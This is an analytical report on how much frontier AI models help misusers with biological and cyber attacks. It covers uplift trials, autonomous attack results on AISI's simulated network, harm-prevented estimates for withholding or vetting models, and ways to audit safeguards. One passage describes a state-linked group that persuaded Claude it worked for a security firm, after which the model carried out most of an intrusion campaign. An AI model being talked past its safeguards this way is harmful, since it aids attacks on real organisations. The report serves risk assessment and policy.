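Other results point to modest help. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, they estimated 1.32.

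Multiplying the 6.6% success rate without AI by a ratio of 1.32 gives 8.7%, or about two extra successes for every 100 novices who try. A trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Nobody is likely to put 5,000 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work, so assessors will probably have to accept wide ranges.

### Novices at a computer

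Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researchers, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical training, and each did coding tasks either with AI or without it. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

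Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance means odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a chance of 18%. Accuracy with AI was therefore about 3.5 times as high as without it, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points.

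On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts without it. The higher score doesn't make the novices experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the models often scored higher alone than with a novice. The novices may have done little more than pass on the model's answers.

AI made no clear difference in one long virology task, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, so nobody had to search for it. This suggests that some of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right source. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help, which may also have affected the scores.

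In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which novices used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a Claude 4 model to help plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group of eight, one unusually able person who scores 80 instead of 40 raises the average by five points. A trial that small can justify caution before a release but cannot reliably measure uplift.

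### Why written and laboratory results differ

Both 2026 trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the gap. The tasks differed, because a written test mainly measures whether someone can get a correct answer, while laboratory work also requires steady hands, clean technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

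Experts also write test questions in precise technical language, which makes them easy for a model to answer. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. People who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

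A large gain in knowledge can become a small gain in laboratory success, because the probabilities of success at each stage multiply. In an invented example, AI raises the chance of having a correct plan from 5% to 17%, and someone with a correct plan carries it out successfully 30% of the time. The chance of overall success then rises from 1.5% to 5.1%. The ratio is still 3.4, but a trial with 75 people in each group would have about one success in one group and four in the other, so random variation could easily hide the effect.

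Laboratory work also gives feedback that a written test does not. The participants had unlimited attempts over eight weeks, so someone without AI could see that cells had died and try again. The written trial may overstate how much AI helps a patient person, and the laboratory trial may not show how much it helps someone who has only one chance.

These trials estimate how much AI as a whole helps people who already have the internet. None of them gave one group the model a developer might withhold and the other group the best model that would remain available. The uplift from one more model is probably smaller, but we cannot tell from these trials by how much.

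### Letting the model attack alone

In cybersecurity, researchers can test a model without human participants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues used in a 2026 paper to evaluate AI agents. The model starts without passwords and has to reach a protected database. This takes 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

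The first full completions came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never did. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. In July, an early version of Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10, according to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*.

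| Model | Completions in 10 attempts | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26–88% |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 | 44–97% |

The ranges in the last column assume that the attempts were independent. Ten attempts are enough to show that the newer Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, but too few to rank it above GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable, a gap at least as wide as 6 completions to 2 would still occur by chance about one time in six. AISI's later report lists 3 completions out of 10 for GPT-5.5 instead of 2, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

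These results also show how quickly the right comparison can change. In April, the best alternative to Mythos Preview on this test was Opus 4.6, so the measured uplift was 30 percentage points (3 of 10 against 0). After OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, the uplift fell to 10 points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics made a similar argument to claim that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. The argument is only partly right, because the public version of GPT-5.5 refuses many requests for exploits, and a misuser who could not get past the refusals had less help than the test implies. Refusals are less of an obstacle with open-weight models, which AISI has also tested on the same network.

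Counting only full completions misses the partial help a model can give. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. A skilled criminal might get past the step where Opus 4.6 gets stuck and hand the rest back to the model, but a novice would be stuck too. So an autonomous test best measures how much a model helps people who contribute nothing themselves.

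Small improvements at each step can also greatly increase how often a model completes an attack. If every step had the same chance of success, a model would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to complete the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and 98.4% of the time to complete it in 6 of 10. This is one reason a model can seem to acquire a dangerous ability suddenly.

The test network is easier to attack than most real ones. It has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker already has a foothold inside. Suppose a real attacker had a 20% chance of getting in and a 30% chance of then avoiding detection. One model's 60% completion rate would fall to 3.6%, and another's 20% rate would fall to 1.2%. The better model would still be three times as likely to succeed, but the difference would shrink from 40 percentage points to 2.4. The ratio between two models' scores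 may therefore be a better guide to real attacks than either score alone, as long as neither model changes the chances of getting in and avoiding detection.

AISI's set-up may also understate what models can do. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could keep going or try again. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. But the true rate per attempt could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, which puts the chance over five attempts between 14% and 98%.

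### Later models and harder targets

Testers have since moved to harder targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), about 2.5 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 (15%). On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage operations that Anthropic also used to test its access tiers, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%. Neither model solved any of the hardest real-system challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

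OpenAI nevertheless reported that, in expert-led assessments, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. The two reports may describe different targets. Experts can also choose promising starting points and give the model better tools, so part of the gap may come from their effort to draw out its abilities. A state or a well-organised criminal group could make the same effort, but an opportunistic misuser probably would not. An assessor should therefore use expert-led results for capable attackers and results from a plain set-up for opportunistic ones.

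Published tests can also become too easy because a model may have seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on known browser flaws. OpenAI suspected this had happened, so it built a new version with 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new version, so memorization does not explain all of its improvement over Sol.

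### Asking experts

Experiments can't measure some quantities, such as how many more criminals would attempt an attack if it became easier, so researchers have to ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack this way. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. They first estimated these numbers for a world without useful AI, mostly from crime statistics and case studies. Then they asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty.

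Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that this format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their disagreements online and revised their answers. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of model ability.

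The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about chances of success. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, two experts who differ by a factor of 1.5 on each can differ by a factor of about five on the total.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, these simulated experts estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the total risk. But in the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimates, the human experts estimated far larger increases than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated results are therefore weak evidence about the size of uplift, and Murray and colleagues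 advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

The method is more useful for finding where experts disagree. If they agree on the chance of success but not on the number of attackers, better data on criminal groups would help more than another test of the model. The method could also be used to estimate how much risk withholding a model would prevent, although Murray and colleagues used it mainly to compare AI with no AI. If experts put the risk at 3 times the no-AI level with the best remaining model, and 3.5 times with the model under review, withholding the new model would prevent an increase of about 17%, not the 250% that a comparison with no AI would suggest.

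### Judging an estimate

A study's estimate can rise or fall depending on its participants' skill, how much time they had, how hard they tried to get the most out of the model, how difficult the target was, and how old the model was when the results came out.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | AISI's network test | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Novices | Novices, some used to working with AI | No human help | Experts imagine criminals of middling skill |
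| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task | 100 million tokens per attempt | No fixed limit |
| Effort with the model | Four-hour course; 40% never uploaded an image | Several models at once, but often worse than a model alone | Scores still rising at the limit | Assumes full use of its abilities |
| Target | Equipped laboratory, materials supplied | Written and coding problems | Undefended network, foothold given | Real firms, as experts picture them |
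| Age of the model | At least six months | About nine months or more | Weeks | About two months |

A test's age matters most where models' abilities change fastest. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, when a test is published eight months after the tested model's release, the newest model can complete tasks more than three times as long as the tested one can. Models may not improve at the same rate in biology, but the laboratory trial still provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

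The trial of novices is even weaker evidence about skilled people. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons. The trial cannot confirm or refute that judgment, because a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and is not held back, as the novices were, by a lack of hands-on skills. The biologist could gain more than a novice from advice on a hard problem, or could gain less because they have less left to learn.

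A single study can also have biases in both directions. Hong and colleagues used models that are now old and people with little practice using them, which probably makes their estimate too low for a determined misuser today. But they also supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real misuser would have to obtain without attracting attention. The true figure for current models could therefore be above their upper figure of 2.62 or below their central estimate of 1.42.

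## From uplift to harm prevented, by type of attacker

An uplift estimate covers one attacker's chance of success. To estimate the harm a restriction prevents, an assessor also needs to know how many attacks take place and how much damage each successful one does. Anterola and colleagues combine all three for cyberattacks. They sort attackers into five tiers by skill, estimate the harm that AI adds in each tier, and adjust it for how the developer releases the model.

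### The calculation

For each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and do $4 million of harm each, or $100 billion in all. They assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these new attempts would succeed (the model's completion rate on AISI's simulated corporate network). That adds 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion of harm a year.

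The paper covers ten kinds of attack this way. The table adds them up by tier.

| Tier | Kinds of attack | Harm a year without AI | Harm added by public access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least skilled) | Password phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.40 billion |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
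| 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 5 (states) | Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

About 73% of the added harm comes from the two least skilled tiers, and only about $0.25 billion from the two most skilled.

The last step is to multiply each tier's added harm by an exposure factor, which is the harm expected under a given form of release divided by the harm expected under ordinary public access. For example, if vetting keeps out nearly all low-skill criminals, so that only a thousandth of their added harm remains, their exposure factor is 0.001 and their added harm falls from $26.4 billion to about $26 million. The next table gives the factors and the resulting totals. The last column shows how the totals change if yearly cybercrime costs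 $100 billion or $1 trillion instead of $500 billion.

| Form of release | Exposure factor, from tier 1 to tier 5 | Added harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 in every tier | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 in every tier | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.090 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
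| Developer's own use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the property damage at which California's 2025 law treats a single incident as catastrophic. The comparison is loose because their totals add up many small crimes over a year. The totals for public access exceed $1 billion across the whole range, with or without filters, while those for vetted access stay below it.

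Taken at face value, the figures suggest that developers should worry more about opportunistic misusers than about states. States do great damage when they succeed, but they attempt few such attacks, and in the calculation AI gives them almost no help. Low-skill criminals do little damage each time but make about 100 million attempts a year. However, not all of these criminals are opportunists. A gang that lives off ransomware against small firms belongs to tier 2 and may work hard to get round a restriction. Tier 1 alone, which is probably closer to opportunistic misuse, accounts for 39% of the total.

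### What withholding one model prevents

These totals compare Mythos Preview with a world in which attackers have no AI, but when a developer withholds one model, attackers still have the others. Anterola and colleagues estimate the added harm at $55.9 billion for a model at the level of GPT-5.5, which the public could already use in late April 2026. They do not subtract this from the $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, but doing so implies that withholding Mythos Preview prevents at most $12 billion of harm a year, or about 18% of its total.

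The difference comes from both tier 3 attacks, which together have 7,500 new attempts a year. GPT-5.5 completed the network test in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the calculation is (0.60 − 0.20) × 7,500 × $4 million, or $12 billion. This equals the figure for ransomware against large firms by coincidence.

In the other four tiers, the calculation gives both models the same effect. Even a model that never completed the network test would add $49.9 billion in harm, nearly all of it through phishing, email fraud and similar crimes. That is plausible, since a criminal does not need a frontier model to write a convincing email. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore prevents none of the harm from low-skill attackers, who cause most of the harm that AI adds. It hinders only skilled criminal groups, which mostly protects large companies and their customers.

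The next table applies the paper's exposure factors to both comparisons. The last column assumes that anyone who cannot use Mythos Preview falls back on an unfiltered model at GPT-5.5's level.

| Release of Mythos Preview | Harm prevented if attackers have no other AI | Harm prevented if a GPT-5.5-level model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Public, with filters | $28.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Vetted access | $67.6 billion | $11.9 billion |
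| Withheld from everyone | $67.9 billion | $12.0 billion |

Vetted access therefore prevents almost as much harm as complete withholding, provided that the vetting works as well as the exposure factor assumes.

The $12 billion estimate depends heavily on a test with ten attempts per model. Each 10-percentage-point difference between the models' completion rates adds $3 billion a year to the estimate. With AISI's first result for Mythos Preview, 3 completions in 10, the harm prevented would be $3 billion. With the results in its later report, 6 for Mythos Preview and 3 for GPT-5.5, it would be $9 billion. The true difference in completion rates could also be zero.

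A developer releasing such a model would probably add filters, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. If filters on both models removed 45% of the tier 3 harm, as the paper assumes, withholding Mythos Preview would prevent $6.6 billion of harm.

### Attackers who are already active

The calculation may also be far too low, because it counts only new attempts and leaves out any help AI gives the criminals behind the original 50,000 ransomware attacks. If AI also raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, public access would add $32 billion of harm through ransomware against large firms instead of $12 billion. Withholding Mythos Preview would then prevent up to $42 billion of harm across both tier 3 attacks, because GPT-5.5, with its 20% completion rate, would not help criminals who already succeed half the time.

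This is only a rough illustration, since a completion rate on an undefended test network is not comparable with a success rate against real companies. But the $12 billion is a maximum only if AI helps nobody who is already attacking, and experienced gangs are at least as likely as newcomers to adopt a better tool.

The low figure for states has the same cause. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI draws less skilled people into elite attacks, where at least 99% of them fail, and that established state hackers get no benefit. If AI instead raised the success rate of existing attacks in tiers 4 and 5 by a tenth, for example from 20% to 22%, the added harm would be about $9 billion a year, or 36 times the paper's figure.

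A second risk study supports a higher figure for advanced attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The researchers asked a small group of security experts and forecasters what would happen if the ability to write the necessary exploits became widely available. Under that assumption, the group's median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The researchers concluded that if AI gave this ability to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers, worms would plausibly do billions of dollars of extra damage a year.

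The two studies differ mainly on whether AI can turn a moderately skilled attacker into an elite one. Anterola and colleagues give such attackers at most a 1% chance, while the worm study assumes that a quarter of them can do the hardest part. Neither figure is a measurement, and the survey was small. Its respondents also disagreed about which release policies would reduce the risk most.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

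Every dollar figure above is proportional to an estimate of what cybercrime costs each year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate is about $500 billion, made up of about $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion lost by businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion spent on defence. The 90% confidence interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

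The business figure relies heavily on judgment. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. About 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per business across all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents, which was a guess, then multiplied by 1.4 million businesses and scaled the result up to the public sector and then to the world by economic output.

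The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of American adults that covered six kinds of crime. Lukosiute and colleagues divide the survey's losses by 30%, the share of cybercrime against individuals that those six kinds made up in earlier FBI data. By 2024 the share had fallen to 14%, and using that number would raise the estimate from about $200 billion to more than $440 billion.

The $100 billion of defence spending should not rise in step with successful attacks, because companies pay for security software whether or not anyone attacks them. Excluding it would reduce all the results by a fifth, so the $12 billion would become $9.6 billion.

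Anterola and colleagues also had to divide the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack. They chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and damages so that the rows add up to the total. They say the large share assigned to the low-skill tiers is a modelling choice, and they have not shown that low-skill attackers do most of the damage.

Some rows look implausible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the 2025 study of nine kinds of cyberattack, cites a finding by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that ransomware victims paid $813 million in 2024. In the study's scenario for small and medium-sized firms, a successful attack earns the criminals about $165,000 and does about $800,000 of harm, nearly five times as much. If that ratio held for all victims, ransomware would have done about $4 billion of harm in 2024, whereas Anterola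 and colleagues assume $155 billion. Chainalysis misses some payments, and large firms that refuse to pay can still lose a great deal, but those gaps would have to be enormous to explain an almost 40-fold difference. Two-thirds of the $12 billion comes from ransomware, so correcting this figure alone could reduce the total to about $4 billion.

In the top tier, the uplift seems too low, but the assumed number of attacks seems far too high. The tier's rows imply about six successful attacks on critical infrastructure every year at $3 billion each, and one national-scale attack at $10 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues give $10 billion as a high estimate for WannaCry, so the baseline assumes an attack of that size nearly every year.

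Better crime statistics will not soon show whether withholding a model limits cybercrime. An extra $12 billion is 2.4% of $500 billion, and Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. If cybercrime rose despite a restriction, nobody could tell from the totals whether the restriction had worked. They suggest tracking narrower signs instead, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many workers fraud operations need.

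### The missing benefit to defenders

The calculation counts what attackers gain from AI but not what defenders gain. Anterola and colleagues tested how much this omission matters by assuming that AI defences cancel part of the added harm in tiers 1 and 2, where spam filters and malware detection are well developed.

| Share of tier 1 and 2 harm cancelled | Total added harm a year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
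| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | About $18.2 billion |

They conclude that public access would still add far more than $1 billion of harm. But this test can neither support nor refute the $12 billion estimate, because that harm lies entirely in tier 3, which they left unchanged. In the paper's baseline, large companies lose $150 billion a year to tier 3 attacks. If public access to Mythos Preview let them prevent 8% of those losses, the benefit would offset the $12 billion of added harm. Companies with vetted access could get much of this benefit without a public release, which strengthens the case for vetting over withholding the model completely.

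Some groups could lose even if the total is positive. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that large firms and rich countries do most of the world's security spending. If AI protects those firms but makes attacks on clinics and small businesses cheaper, the average improves while the people with the weakest defences are worse off.

### Exposure factors and how to audit them

The exposure factors have the weakest support of all the inputs. Anterola and colleagues chose them without a source and call them targets for an audit. For each tier,

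exposure factor = A × C × T × D + L.

The table explains the letters and gives one way to measure each.

| Part | Meaning | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A (access) | Share of attackers who get in | Send false applicants through the identity and purpose checks |
| C (capability) | How much of the model's ability remains available to them | Run attack tests under the safeguards, including jailbreaks |
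| T (throughput) | How many attempts they can make | Check usage limits, including across several accounts |
| D (detection failure) | Share of misuse that monitoring misses | Plant simulated attacks among normal use |
| L (leakage) | Use that bypasses the controls altogether | Review stolen accounts, insiders, resale and security of the weights |

The paper assumes that only 1% of low-skill criminals pass the checks for vetted access, but that nearly all state attackers do because they can pose as legitimate customers. The final factors are 0.001 for low-skill criminals and 0.090 for state attackers. If leakage is ignored, these figures imply that capability, throughput and detection together remove about 90% of the harm from attackers who pass.

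Anthropic's own test casts doubt on this. Under its Red Team Access tier, Claude Opus 5.5 completed as many simulated operations as it did without safeguards, so C is close to 1 there. Nearly all of the reduction in harm would have to come from usage limits and monitoring. If they removed only half of the harm, vetted access would add about $1.6 billion a year instead of $0.32 billion, exceeding the $1 billion reference.

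The factors for filters are also questionable. Anterola and colleagues assume that filters remove 40% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 55% of the harm from states. The reverse may be true, because a skilled group has more time and knowledge to find a jailbreak. But their assumption could still be right, because a request for an exploit against a power station is easier to recognise than a phishing email, which looks much like an ordinary business email. Only tests with attackers of different skill could show which effect is stronger.

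To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a restriction has to cut overall exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. An auditor can test part of this fairly cheaply. If 200 well-prepared false applicants apply and none gets in, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such applicants would succeed. But the result holds only for applicants as well prepared as those in the test, and it doesn't cover someone who buys an approved customer's password.

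### Which attackers use AI

Threat reports from 2025 and 2026 provide a partial check on the ranking of attackers, and they are consistent with the calculation that AI has mostly increased the number and speed of fairly ordinary attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers' tools look for systems exposed to the internet and try weak passwords, without relying on new flaws. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attackers use cheap open models or illegally resold access.

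ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to carry out several stages of a break-in, shows how this can help less skilled people. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

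There is also evidence for a large effect in the middle of the ranking. In *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation-state hackers*, DiMolfetta reports that Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, said AI lets mid-tier criminal groups work at a scale they could not otherwise reach and gives many of them abilities like those of states. If he is right, the calculation's most important omission is the help that established gangs get. The security company Arete is more cautious. It studied an AI-assisted campaign against FortiGate network devices and concluded that AI makes such work more efficient but does not replace technical skill.

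The reports fit the paper's near-zero figure for states much less well. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Lawfare, the group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, after the attackers persuaded it that they worked for a security company. Anthropic later gave this campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used no more techniques than medium-risk groups did. They stood out because they had built software around the model to connect the stages of an attack.

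State hackers have used AI in other ways since then. Google Cloud found groups linked to China and North Korea using it to look for software flaws. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers retrain open models for their own intelligence needs. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that in December 2026, US officials suspected China-affiliated hackers of using ARTEX to break into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the accusation.

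None of these reports can confirm that low-skill attackers cause 73% of the harm. A developer sees only the misuse it detects on its own models, and security agencies concentrate on serious cases. *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (The Record, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that hostile governments were behind most of the nationally significant incidents the agency handled. Low-skill attackers could still cause most of the harm in dollars, because millions of small frauds never reach the NCSC. But dollars are a poor measure of what states do. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out stolen intellectual property and damage to national security, which are often the purpose of a state's attack. The $0.25 billion is therefore weak evidence that keeping a model from states is nearly worthless.

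### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues give the same formula for biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but they do not put numbers in it. For cyberattacks, analysts can check their guesses against breach records, crime surveys and test results. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times to show how often people try, how often they succeed or how many victims to expect. Experts can still estimate these numbers, but they have no data to check the estimates against.

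Invented numbers can illustrate how wide the uncertainty could be. Suppose experts think that someone attempts such an attack between once a century and once a year, that each attempt has a 0.1% to 5% chance of success, and that a successful attack kills between 1,000 and 10 million people. The expected toll then ranges from one death a century to 500,000 deaths a year, which is too wide a range to sensibly base any policy on its midpoint.

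Biology also lacks a test like AISI's network, in which a model attempts a whole attack. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, perhaps enhance it, stabilise it and release it, all while avoiding detection. Most tests cover only planning and design. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering more than that, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the doubling that Anthropic had set as a warning level. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no reported margins of error, so the changes from one model to the next may be due to chance.

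Large gains in planning might add little risk if attackers still fail at the physical stages, but Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this, because there are several ways to obtain or release an agent and laboratory automation is making some of the physical work easier. They propose that experts estimate AI's effect on each stage separately and that analysts combine the estimates in a simulation. Stricter safeguards would follow if, for example, the chance of success more than doubled in at least a tenth of the simulated cases, with the gains concentrated in obtaining, stabilising and releasing the agent. A developer could use such a rule to decide when to restrict a model, but not to calculate how many deaths the restriction would prevent.

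## Substitutes and how long a restriction works

Withholding a model takes from misusers only its advantage over the best substitute they can get. That advantage shrinks as other developers catch up, so a restriction prevents less harm over time even if nobody relaxes it. For one kind of attack, the harm prevented in a month is

attempts × (chance of success with the withheld model − chance with the best substitute) × harm per success.

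The estimate that withholding Mythos Preview prevents $12 billion of harm a year depends on a gap of 40 percentage points between that model and GPT-5.5. That is $1 billion a month, but only while the gap stays at 40 points. If the gap closes steadily over eight months, the restriction prevents $4 billion of harm in total. If it stays at 40 points for eight months, until an equally capable public model appears, the total is $8 billion. A yearly figure is therefore misleading for a restriction that may work for less than a year.

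### Harm postponed and harm prevented

Some of that harm still happens later. Suppose a model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model fix 600 of them before attackers get a substitute. Attackers can still use the other 400, so the restriction only delays those attacks.

How much harm a delay prevents depends on the crime. If a gang would commit 10 frauds a month with a model's help but gets the model six months late, it commits 60 fewer frauds, because it cannot recover the lost months. A group that wants to copy one company's customer database will copy it six months later, unless the company has used the time to secure it. An assessor should count the 60 frauds as prevented and the database theft as postponed.

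### RAND's model of how controls wear out

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, published by the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) explains why controls on a dangerous capability can weaken even when policy stays the same. In the model, each actor weighs the capability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has shown that something is possible, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, the capability becomes worth acquiring for actors who previously found it too expensive.

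The control regime, meaning the rules and agencies that keep the capability from untrustworthy actors, can allow only limited access. As more actors want the capability, the regime has to stop more of them, and it may eventually be unable to keep up.

In an example with invented numbers, acquiring a capability costs $100 million at first, and the cost halves every year. Each halving doubles the number of hostile groups willing to pay for it. The regime can tolerate 10 such groups. Stopping each additional group costs $2 million a year, and the regime has $100 million a year to spend.

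| Year | Cost of acquiring it | Groups that want it | Groups to stop | Enforcement bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $50 million | 20 | 10 | $20 million |
| 2 | $25 million | 40 | 30 | $60 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | 80 | 70 | $140 million |

The money runs out after about two years and seven months. An export control that doubles the cost of acquisition delays every row by a year, so the regime lasts a year longer. Quadrupling the cost gains two years. With these assumptions,

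time gained = time it takes the cost to halve × log₂(factor by which the control raises the cost).

Better enforcement can gain more time. Suppose enforcement still costs $20 million for the first 10 groups, but the cost only doubles each time the number of groups quadruples. It then reaches $100 million after about four years and eight months. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors to monitor rises.

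Raising the cost of a capability changes the decision only for actors who find it barely worth the price. A state that values it at $1 billion will still pay if the price rises from $50 million to $100 million, and a petty thief will not pay either amount.

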